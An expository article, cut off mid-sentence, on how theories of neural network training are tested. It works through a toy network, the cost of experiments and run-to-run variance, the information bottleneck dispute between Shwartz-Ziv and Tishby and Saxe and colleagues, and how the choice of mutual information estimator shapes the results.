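# Testing Theories of Neural Network Training When Experiments Are Expensive and Contested

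## What a theory of neural network training claims, and why it is hard to test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, and training is the procedure by which a computer sets those weights from examples. Engineers found most of this procedure by trial and error, and researchers later proposed explanations for why certain designs or ways of training gave good networks. A theory of training is an explanation of this kind. It may explain why networks learn at all, why some learn faster than others, or why a network does well on data it was not trained on. Several of the best-known theories circulated widely before anyone had tested them well, and some did badly when they were later tested carefully.

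### A network small enough to work by hand

A small network might predict whether a banana is ripe from two measurements, its softness and its yellowness. Both numbers go to each of two hidden neurons, whose outputs go to one output neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. A hidden neuron then applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function, to the sum. Two common choices are tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and the numbers a layer outputs are its activations. This network has six weights, four into the hidden layer and two into the output.

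Suppose a banana has softness 0.5 and yellowness 1. If the first hidden neuron has weights 2 and 1, its sum is 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. If the second has weights 1 and −1, its sum is −0.5, and ReLU makes it 0. With output weights of 0.3 and 0.8, the network's answer is 0.6. The banana is ripe, so its label, the correct answer, is 1. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. Here it is the squared difference between the answer and the label, (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

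Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (all the slopes together are the gradient), and the computer moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by its slope times a constant called the learning rate. For the output weight of 0.3, the slope is −1.6. Suppose the other weights stay fixed. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the output weight to 0.46, so the answer becomes 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.0064. With the same rule and the same banana, a learning rate of 0.3 moves the weight to 0.78, so the answer becomes 1.56 and the loss rises to 0.31, about twice what it was before the step.

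A real training set has many examples, say 1,000 labelled bananas. Full-batch gradient descent averages the slopes over all 1,000 before every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages them over a small random batch, perhaps ten bananas, and draws a new batch for each step. Each SGD step needs less computation but is less accurate, which adds jitter to the weights' path. Large networks nearly always train with some version of SGD.

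The computer chooses the starting weights and the order of the training examples at random. A number called the random seed determines both, so a new seed gives a different network. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the resulting variation in final loss for a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0076 across five runs that differed only in their starting weights, 0.0072 across five that differed only in data order, and 0.0082 across five that differed in both. Five runs are few for estimating a spread, so the true standard deviations may well be equal, but changing both things clearly did not double the variation. A small disturbance seems to be enough to make a run diverge from the others.

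Generalisation is how well the trained network does on data it was not trained on, such as 200 bananas held back for testing. A large network can usually fit its training examples with many different settings of its weights, some of which generalise better than others. Most theories of training aim to explain why the training procedure finds settings that generalise well.

### Entropy and mutual information

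Some of these theories are about information, which Claude Shannon taught engineers to measure in bits. The entropy of a variable $X$ is the uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. The mutual information between two variables is how many bits knowing one of them tells you about the other:

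$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T)$$

where $H(X|T)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for somebody who knows $T$.

Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Let $X$ be the full result, $T$ the number of heads, and $Y$ whether the first coin landed heads. $X$ has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Half of the time $T$ is 0 or 2, which determines $X$. The other half of the time $T$ is 1, which leaves two equally likely results, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so $I(X;T)$ is 1.5 bits. $Y$ has 1 bit of entropy. $T$ determines $Y$ when it is 0 or 2, but when $T$ is 1 the first coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so $I(T;Y)$ is 0.5 bits. Keeping only the number of heads therefore loses 0.5 of the 2 bits about the full result and 0.5 of the 1 bit about the first coin.

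In a neural network, $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label, and $T$ is the activations of a layer. Mutual information is harder to calculate here than for the coins, which have four outcomes with known probabilities. Activations are real numbers with endless possible values, and nobody knows the true probability distribution of the inputs. Researchers therefore have to estimate the mutual information from a finite sample, and every estimator makes its own assumptions.

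### Three claims in one sentence

A theory of training often fits in one sentence and still contains three claims. Here is an invented one, for a banana network with a few hundred hidden neurons: the noise of SGD silences neurons, and silent neurons make the network generalise. (A silent neuron puts out zero for every banana.)

The phenomenon claim is that neurons fall silent during training. Testing it requires counting the silent neurons at each stage, with many seeds, several learning rates, and both tanh and ReLU. Tanh hardly ever gives an exact zero, so experimenters have to choose a cut-off, and the count should hold up under a different one. The comparison should also include untrained networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that two popular methods for interpreting networks give plausible results even when the networks' weights are still random.

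The claim that silent neurons cause good generalisation is a performance claim. If networks with more silent neurons also do better on new bananas, that correlation is only weak support, because a third factor such as the learning rate may produce both. To test the claim, the researcher needs to force neurons to be silent in some networks, keep them active in others, and change as little else as possible.

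The mechanism claim is that the noise of SGD causes neurons to fall silent. Full-batch gradient descent has no such noise, so if neurons fall silent under it as well, the noise cannot be necessary, though the other two claims may still be true.

A phenomenon can be real even when the natural guess about its value is wrong. Biderman and colleagues recount the case of selective neurons, which respond only to one class of picture, such as dogs. These neurons exist, and they looked like a promising way to understand how a network works. Later experiments found that they damage performance, and researchers eventually found that they are left over from early training.

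An explanation can also fit the known facts without ruling out any result. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) gives a deliberately silly example in which training favours weights that are prime numbers, and accuracy jumps suddenly when the density of primes changes. Someone could tailor such a story to any single phenomenon, but it would not help predict the next one. Even a sensible explanation remains untested, meaning that no experiment has yet separated the cause it proposes from rival causes, until someone finds a case where the rival explanations predict different results.

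The cleanest way to find such cases is to make predictions before a run, but Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers seldom do. The main exception is the scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. Biderman and colleagues also warn that a curve fitted to past runs can predict well even when no one understands what drives the result. A good theory must predict successfully, but successful prediction alone does not establish the mechanism.

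### Easy to record, hard to repeat

People who study training have an advantage over almost all other experimenters because they can record every weight, activation and gradient, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Small runs are also very cheap. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) trained an image classifier with 1.97 million weights to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures, in 3.29 seconds. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a newer chip than the one Jordan used. At $3.00 an hour, Jordan's run would cost about a quarter of a cent.

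Training Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took an estimated 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations, over a trillion times as many as Jordan's classifier needed. The estimate comes from an undated overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, which lists the training run as the largest known. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million, though the uncertainty is large because xAI's public statements are vague. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if the trend has held, the largest runs of late 2026 cost well over a billion dollars.

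Old models get cheaper to retrain. Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026) beat the test score of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a model that took three hours and about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run in 2019. But people most want to understand the new models. Their developers run many experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. Still, repeating a final run just to check whether a result holds would be hard to justify.

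Cost matters so much because results depend on many settings at once. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) attributes the behaviour of large models to a coupled training pipeline, not to the architecture (the layout of the network) alone. The study varies seven settings: the scale of the starting weights, the optimiser (the exact update rule), batch size, learning rate, regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting), depth and seed. Testing every combination of three values for each would take 2,187 runs, or two hours on one chip at Jordan's speed. The study therefore uses small image networks, not language models.

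Detecting a small effect takes many training runs, even when nothing else varies. The accuracy of Jordan's classifier typically has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points between runs, and Jordan calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes 133 runs on average. This assumes that the baseline's average accuracy is known exactly. If the baseline and the modified version both had to be trained afresh, each would need about twice as many runs.

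Researchers often run an experiment only once, even when the language model is modest in size. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs throughout, citing the cost. To check how much results vary, the study took a model with 1.6 billion weights that was 90% of the way through training and finished it three times on different data. The average scores over ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This check may understate the variation between full runs, because the three models shared their starting weights and the first 90% of their training, where much of the divergence between seeds could arise. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports much more variation for models with 1.3 billion weights. The seed or data order alone can change their accuracy by 2 to 4%, as much as many reported improvements. Averaging over ten tests probably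 explains part of the difference between the two studies, since scores on single tests varied by more than a point even among the three near-identical models.

Whether one run is enough depends on the effect being measured. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from a first round of training on artificial data, and its main experiments rely on single runs. For one configuration with two extra seeds, the three runs gave similar average gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a test of grammar, the same three runs gave effects ranging from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with only one run could have reported that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

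To avoid the noise, Allen-Zhu trains small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links several steps long. Differences between architectures then show up clearly and with little compute, but the method assumes that the artificial tasks stand in for real language. Allen-Zhu reports that early results from real models of 1 to 8 billion weights agree closely with those from the small models, which is encouraging for the architectures tested.

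Even when researchers can afford an experiment, poor measurement can lead them to reject a correct hypothesis. Biderman and colleagues describe the hypothesis that language models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The first experiments found that order made no difference, but later ones with better methods found the effect.

### Replication and intervention

Replication is repeating an experiment as described, at its most basic by running the same code with new seeds. It guards against luck and against settings that the original report left out. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) replicated the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, adding nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went much the same way in most of the 50 runs, but there were a few outliers, and someone who had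 trained only one of those could not have known it was an outlier.

Replication across architectures repeats the experiment on other kinds or sizes of network to test how widely a claim holds. If the replication fails, the original observation still stands, but the claim must be narrowed, for example to networks with tanh activations or to small networks.

In an intervention experiment, researchers change the supposed cause directly and check whether the effect changes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how much work a good intervention experiment takes. They trained 278 copies of a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The copies differed only in random seed, and their final losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park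 then trained each copy further on a new task, working out angles between cities. The test examples mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, which the examples in this further training never did. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across the copies.

They suspected that the seed determines what sort of internal map of the cities a network forms, and that the map determines how well the network generalises. A simple measurement of the map picked out good networks better than chance, but that was only a correlation, so they supplied the map themselves by feeding each city's true coordinates into the network. Test accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. The coordinates also gave each city a consistent marker, which might have explained the improvement, so they ran a control with the coordinates shuffled among the cities. Accuracy stayed at 0.17.

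Next they trained two poor networks to imitate the internal activations of a good one. Their test accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27, while a poor network trained to imitate the good one's outputs stayed at 0.07. The good network was one of three that had scored 0.40 or more, so imitating its activations carried over only part of its advantage. This suggests that the map matters and that something else probably does too.

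Finally, Yang and Park repeated the transplant on two of the Pythia models, using a two-step reasoning test. The model with 160 million weights reached an accuracy of 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control that imitated its own earlier activations. The model with 410 million weights beat its control in 22 of 24 settings, though only when the transplanted activations came from the deep layers. Both models are transformers, like the city networks, and Yang and Park did not try the experiment on image networks.

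## The information bottleneck theory and the first attempt to replicate it

The information bottleneck theory makes all three kinds of claim about neural networks. Its phenomenon claim is that layers first gain information about their inputs and later lose some of it. Its performance claim is that losing this information makes networks generalise, and its mechanism claim is that the noise in SGD causes the loss of information. The best-known evidence came from one very small network. The first team to replicate the experiment got the same result, but the loss of information disappeared when they changed the activation function.

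### What the theory says a layer should keep

Naftali Tishby, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed the information bottleneck with two colleagues in 1999, as a general method for summarising data. Given an input $X$ and a label $Y$, the method looks for the summary $T$ of the input that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The information bottleneck objective penalizes information kept about the input and rewards information kept about the label. The constant $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label offsets.

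In the two-coin example, let $X$ be the full result, $Y$ be whether the first coin landed heads, and $\beta$ be 3. Keeping the full result scores 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. Keeping the number of heads scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0, the same as keeping nothing. Keeping only the first coin scores 1 − 3 × 1 = −2, the lowest and therefore best of the four, because it drops the second coin and loses nothing about the label. If $\beta$ is below 1, keeping a bit about the label adds more to the score than it subtracts, so keeping nothing is best.

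In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to neural networks by treating each layer's activations as a summary of the input. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so in theory it cannot contain more information about the input than the previous layer did. Later layers also cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer lost. On this view, a good network discards information irrelevant to the label layer by layer and keeps the rest.

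### The 2017 experiment

Tishby and his doctoral student Ravid Shwartz-Ziv tried to observe this in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, so identifying an input takes 12 bits of information. The network had to sort the strings into two classes, so the label carries at most 1 bit. The network had layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh neurons, followed by two output neurons, with fewer than 300 parameters in total. They trained it with SGD.

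Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information by binning, which treats all values within an interval as the same. They divided the range of each tanh neuron's output into 30 equal bins, so the layer of three neurons has 30³, or 27,000, possible states. They could run all 4,096 inputs through the network and count how many landed in each state. The layer's estimated information about the input is the full 12 bits if every input lands in a different state, and lower if some inputs share a state.

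They plotted the results in the information plane, a graph with a layer's information about the input on the horizontal axis and its information about the label on the vertical axis. Each layer traced a path during training. In the initial fitting phase, the path went up and to the right as the layer gained information about both the input and the label. The path then turned left in the compression phase, as the layer slowly lost information about the input.

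Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby credited the compression phase with the good generalisation of deep networks, and argued that SGD should produce this compression. Early in training, the gradients from different examples mostly agree, so the average gradient is large relative to their spread, and the weights drift steadily in one direction. Later the average shrinks below the spread, and the weights move mostly at random. According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, this random movement makes the weights as random as they can be while the training error stays low. Such weights should maximise the uncertainty, $H(X|T)$, about which input produced a given set of activations. Because $H(X)$ is fixed at 12 bits, the layer's information about the input falls as $H(X|T)$ rises.

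The theory attracted attention quickly. ELSC's *In memoriam*, the web page of Tishby's lab, says the theory was "noticed – at last!" and links to a *Quanta Magazine* article prompted by a talk Tishby gave in Berlin in June 2017. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, counted more than 700 citations of the 2017 paper, which had still not passed peer review.

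### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues published *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* in 2019, after ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted an earlier version in 2018. They began by repeating the experiment with code that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby supplied. Their tanh network went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase, much as in the original.

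Then they changed the activation function to ReLU. A ReLU neuron has no maximum output, so they trained the network first, found the largest activation it had reached during training, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. There was no compression phase, but the network still generalised well.

The first network was tiny and its task artificial, so the replication also tested larger networks on MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Each had 784 inputs, a layer of 1,024 neurons, three layers of 20, and 10 outputs. The replication used a different estimator for these networks, which assumes Gaussian noise has been added to the activations and calculates how well the inputs could still be told apart. The tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network did so only in its output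 layer, whose neurons used an activation function that levels off at both ends, as tanh does. Each network was trained only once because of the computation required.

For the small network, Saxe and colleagues averaged the noise-based estimates over 50 runs and again found compression with tanh, though less than with binning, and none with ReLU. A third estimator, based on the distances between neighbouring activations, gave the same pattern over another 50 runs, with compression in several of the tanh layers. They also tried two other activation functions. Networks with softsign, which levels off at both ends but more gently than tanh, compressed modestly, while those with softplus, a smoothed ReLU, did not compress. Whether a network compressed therefore depended much more on whether its activation function levelled off at both ends than on which of these three estimators they used.

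### One neuron, worked through

To explain the pattern, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to a single hidden neuron. The input $X$ is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron multiplies it by a weight $w$ and applies tanh, and $T$ is the bin that the output lands in, out of 30 equal bins from −1 to 1. Since $X$ determines $T$ completely, $H(T|X)$ is zero, and the information is just the entropy of the bins:

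$$I(X;T) = H(T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of landing in bin $i$. If the bin runs from $b_i$ to $b_{i+1}$, then $p_i$ is the probability that $X$ lies between $\tanh^{-1}(b_i)/w$ and $\tanh^{-1}(b_{i+1})/w$.

The top bin, for example, runs from 0.933 to 1, and tanh goes above 0.933 when the number fed into it is above 1.68. With a weight of 1, that requires an $X$ above 1.68, which happens 4.6% of the time. With a weight of 10, an $X$ above 0.168 is enough, so 43% of inputs land in the top bin and another 43% in the bottom one. The figures below come from repeating this calculation for all 30 bins at several weights. The ReLU column uses bins of the same width, as many as the outputs need.

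| Weight $w$ | Tanh: share of inputs in the two end bins | Tanh: information (bits) | ReLU: information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 57% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

When the weight is tiny, every tanh output is so close to zero that it lands in one of the two middle bins. The bin then shows only whether $X$ was positive or negative, which is 1 bit. The outputs spread out as the weight grows, and at a weight of 1 they fill the 30 bins almost evenly, so the information is close to its maximum of $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. With larger weights the outputs pile up at the two ends, and the information falls back towards 1 bit because the bin again shows little more than the sign of $X$.

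ReLU has no upper limit where outputs can accumulate. The negative half of the inputs gives zero whatever the weight, while the positive half spreads over more bins as the weight grows. Once the weight is large, each tenfold increase adds about 1.7 bits.

Training moves a tanh network down the rows of this table. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so a network with small weights can compute only linear functions of its input. For the network to learn anything else, its weights have to grow until the outputs of some neurons start to level off. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the weights grew in their networks, and that the activations of the last three tanh layers ended up in the top and bottom bins.

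The tanh neuron shows compression even though it loses no information about $X$. Its exact output determines $X$, even at a weight of 100. For the same reason, the true mutual information in a network without noise is generally infinite. The ReLU neuron does lose information, because it outputs zero for every negative input, yet its measured information keeps rising. In this model, both the rise and the fall come from sorting the outputs into bins of a fixed width, which the network itself does not use.

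The full network behaved the same way when Saxe and colleagues made the bins equally wide in terms of the sum going into each tanh neuron, which packs the bins closely together near −1 and 1. The network and training were unchanged, but compression disappeared from most layers. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's arithmetic, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers compressed, near the end of training, when their outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number. I think this damages the phenomenon claim more than the ReLU result does, because it removes the compression from the network in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found it.

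### Compression and generalisation come apart

Networks with tanh or ReLU neurons are hard to analyse exactly, so Saxe and colleagues also studied deep linear networks, in which each neuron simply outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. When the inputs to a linear network are Gaussian, its activations are Gaussian too. By assuming a fixed amount of added noise, they could therefore calculate the mutual information exactly from a formula, without binning or an estimator. The data came from a "teacher", another linear network with random weights, whose outputs the "student" network had to learn from noisy examples. This also let them calculate exactly how well the student generalised.

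The linear networks never compressed. One generalised well, but another, with 100 inputs and 100 training examples, overfitted badly, doing much worse on new data than on its training examples. The two networks' information about the input changed in much the same way during training, so no one could have used it to tell which network would generalise.

Compression did not guarantee good generalisation either. When Saxe and colleagues trained the small tanh network on only 30% of the data, it overfitted modestly and still compressed substantially. Together with the earlier runs, this gave them examples of all four combinations of compressing or not and generalising well or not.

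They also give an argument that doesn't require training a network. A linear network with one hidden neuron multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Weights of 3 and 1 give the same output as weights of 1 and 3, so the two networks generalise identically. But if the assumed noise has a variance of 1, the hidden neuron's information about a standard Gaussian input is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+w_1^2)$, which is 1.7 bits for the first network and 0.5 bits for the second. This information therefore cannot, by itself, determine how well a network generalises.

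These results show that compression, measured in this way, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, but they leave open whether it sometimes helps. None of these experiments forced a network to compress while holding everything else fixed, and swapping tanh for ReLU changes much more than compression. The linear networks' task was also unusually featureless, with every direction of the input carrying equal information. Saxe and colleagues note that in real tasks the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant, but they did not investigate this possibility.

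One of their experiments does support the intuition behind the theory. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the label and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input showed no compression, but its information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the 30 useful ones increased. So the network learned to discard irrelevant information, but it did so while it was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

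### Taking away the noise

The claim that noise in SGD causes compression was the easiest to test by intervention, because full-batch gradient descent removes the noise. Saxe and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with full-batch gradient descent and with SGD, using one random example per SGD step. The tanh networks compressed robustly under both methods, and the ReLU results were also much the same under both. The noise was therefore not necessary for the compression in these networks.

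They also looked for the change from drifting to wandering, when the average gradient becomes small relative to its spread. This change occurred in every network they examined, including ReLU and linear networks that never compressed, so it is not enough to cause compression.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. Even if SGD makes the final weights as random as possible, that randomness is uncertainty about which weights a training run will produce, while $H(X|T)$ is uncertainty about which input a single trained network has received. Saxe and colleagues point out that there is no general reason for one to follow from the other. A network with randomly chosen weights can still produce different activations for every input.

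### The proponents' replies

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby joined ICLR's public review of this paper and replied that Saxe and colleagues had failed to see compression because their estimates of mutual information were poor. This defends the claim that compression occurs, but it doesn't explain why tanh networks compress under full-batch gradient descent, or why a network can compress and still overfit.

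The reply has some force against the ReLU results, which depend on bins or assumed noise just as the tanh results do. It is weaker against the linear network results, which required no estimation once the noise had been chosen. Saxe and colleagues make this point in the journal version, and insist that the choice of bins or noise is a separate matter from the accuracy of the estimator. In the conference abstract, they wrote that none of the three claims "hold true in the general case". In the 2019 journal abstract, they added that the claims reflect the assumptions needed to get a finite value for the information.

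Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which Tishby supervised, restates all three claims. It acknowledges "conflicting results" on the phenomenon claim and cites later work that did find compression, including experiments on networks that contain real noise. The claim still has supporters, including de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), who propose that learning consists of a fast fitting phase followed by a slower compression phase and report that the timing matches in two rather different settings.

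The thesis supports the performance claim with a mathematical bound on the generalisation error that shrinks exponentially as a layer compresses its input. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, later proved that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error. An upper limit on the error of networks that compress does not imply that other networks generalise badly, so such a result is compatible with a ReLU network that does well without compressing. It supports a weaker claim than the 2017 claim that compression explains why deep networks in general do so well.

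Shwartz-Ziv also reports that compression contributed to generalisation in infinitely wide networks, an idealised case in which many information quantities can be calculated exactly. That work, with Alex Alemi, is hard to count as clear support, because Geiger had already listed it among the studies that observed no compression and argued against a causal link with generalisation. After reviewing 20 studies, Geiger found the evidence against such a link more convincing than the evidence for it.

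The mechanism claim got the weakest defence. In slides for a September 2018 tutorial, months after the ICLR paper, Tishby (2018) still attributed compression to SGD converging to a maximally random distribution of weights. The thesis repeats the argument three years later. Its survey of the theory's reception mentions that Saxe and colleagues saw no compression with ReLU, but omits that their tanh networks compressed without noise from SGD.

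## How the choice of mutual information estimator changes the result

For most of the networks in the dispute, the true mutual information between the input and a layer was either infinite or constant throughout training. The curves that both sides published came from the methods they used to get a finite number. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that poor estimates had hidden the compression in ReLU networks, assuming that better estimates would reveal it, but for most of the disputed networks better estimates could not have done so.

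### Why the true value does not move

As with the single tanh neuron, the mutual information between the input and the activations in any deterministic network (one that adds no noise) equals the entropy of the activations, $H(T)$. With a continuous input, that entropy is generally infinite. Suppose the input is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a single neuron applies tanh to it. Each binary digit of the input is like an independent flip of a fair coin, so it holds 1 bit of information, and there are infinitely many digits. Because tanh can be inverted, the neuron's exact output determines all of them and so carries infinitely many bits about the input. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the mutual information is also infinite in whole networks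 with continuous inputs, for many common activation functions and almost every setting of the weights.

Researchers can avoid the infinity by treating the $N$ examples in their data set as the only possible inputs. Identifying one of them takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or 12 bits for the 4,096 strings in the 2017 experiment. Two different examples almost never give the same activations, so the activations still identify the example, and the mutual information is $\log_2 N$ in every layer, before and after training. (A narrow ReLU layer can be an exception, because it cannot distinguish two inputs that switch off all its neurons.) The information about the label is constant for the same reason, so a layer's true path through the information plane is a single point.

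The published plots showed curves instead because they measured the information in binned activations, which is a different quantity, as *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warns that getting finite values generally requires an extra choice, such as a bin width or an amount of noise, and that this choice can materially change the path.

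The problem also affects attempts to train a deterministic network by minimising the information bottleneck objective. Amjad and Geiger show that the objective is either infinite or flat with occasional jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

### Binning measures how tightly points cluster

Geiger illustrates the effect of bin width with an imaginary layer of two neurons. The data set has 512 examples, split equally among four classes. The layer's activations for each example are a point on a plane, and a grid divides the plane into bins. The estimated information about the input is the entropy of the distribution of points across the bins.

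| Width of the bins | Estimated information about the input | Estimated information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every point has its own bin | about 9 bits | 2 bits |
| Each class spreads over several bins | about 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Each class fills one bin | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Nearly all points share one bin | about 0 bits | about 0 bits |

The top row is $\log_2 512$, the maximum for 512 examples, and the third row is $\log_2 4$. A researcher can therefore get almost any estimate from 0 to 9 bits by choosing the bin width.

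Halving all the activations has the same effect on the estimate as doubling the bin width. The estimate can therefore fall during training because all the activations shrink, or because those within each class move closer together. If each class forms its own cluster, the estimate for the input falls towards 2 bits, and the estimate for the label rises to 2 bits if it was not there already. Clustering can thus produce both the fitting phase and the compression phase. Geiger concludes that information planes can still show something real about training if readers interpret them as showing the geometry of the activations.

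The number of neurons also affects the estimate. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes that with $m$ bins per neuron and $d$ neurons, the estimate cannot exceed $d \log_2 m$, which is about 9.8 bits for two neurons with 30 bins each. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of 2 neurons came just before a layer of 12. The later layer had the higher estimate throughout training, which is impossible for true mutual information because a layer cannot regain information that the previous one lost. In wide layers, the estimate can instead stay near its maximum. In one image network, every layer stayed at about $\log_2 N$ even with only two bins per neuron, because so many neurons gave nearly every picture its own pattern.

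Bins that adapt to the activations remove the effect of overall scale. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets the bin edges so that each bin holds roughly the same number of activations, and recalculates them during training. For the same ReLU network, this gave more compression than fixed bins did. Geiger finds plots made with adaptive bins particularly hard to interpret, because the bins are narrower where activations are denser.

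### Adding noise, or measuring distances to neighbours

The noise-based estimates of Saxe and colleagues came from a kernel density estimator. It replaces each point with a small Gaussian cloud, which has the same effect as adding noise and so makes the information finite. If $t_i$ is the layer's activations for example $i$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, an upper limit on the information is

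$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log_2\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponential is close to 1 when two points are much less than $\sigma$ apart and close to 0 when they are much more than $\sigma$ apart, so the bracket is roughly the fraction of all points near point $i$. If every point is isolated, that fraction is $1/N$ and the formula gives $\log_2 N$. Four tight, well-separated classes give a fraction of 1/4, or 2 bits, and a single tight cluster gives 0 bits. The noise level therefore plays the same role as the bin width.

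Too much noise can produce an impossible estimate. Geiger cites a network that classified 96.93% of handwritten digits correctly, although by the kernel estimate its last layer contained only about 1 bit of information about the digit. With ten equally common digits, Fano's inequality implies that such accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits.

Nearest-neighbour estimators need neither bins nor added noise. The best known is KSG, named after its inventors Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each sample, it finds the $k$th nearest neighbour and assumes that samples are spread evenly over the region extending to that neighbour, so a closer neighbour implies a higher density. It then compares the density of the pairs $(x, t)$ with the separate densities of $x$ and $t$.

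The assumption fails when $x$ nearly determines $t$. The pairs then lie along a thin curve, most of the region around each sample is empty, and the estimated density is too low. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) proves that, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the true information $I$, the number of samples must be at least

$$N \ge C\exp\left(\frac{I-\varepsilon}{d-1}\right)+1$$

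where $d$ is the total number of dimensions and the information is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For KSG with $k = 1$, the constant $C$ is 1. If $x$ and $t$ are single numbers, estimating 10 nats to within 1 nat takes at least 8,100 samples, and estimating 20 nats takes at least 178 million. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs the true value is infinite, so no sample is large enough.

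### Estimators that need training

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a second neural network called a critic. The critic receives an input and a set of activations and gives the pair a score, $f(x,t)$. Some pairs are true ones, and others combine the input from one example with the activations from another. Training adjusts the critic to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

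$$I(X;T) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f(x,t)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{f(x,t)}\right]$$

The two sides are equal for an ideal critic, so MINE relies on training to find a good critic and on the samples to give accurate averages. The second average is hard to estimate because a single shuffled pair with a score of 20 contributes as much to it as 485 million pairs with a score of 0. If such pairs are rare, the sample will probably contain none, and the mutual information estimate will be too high. When one does appear, the estimate drops sharply.

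InfoNCE is more stable. It gives the critic one input and $K$ sets of activations, and the critic has to pick out the set that belongs to the input. The estimate is the average of

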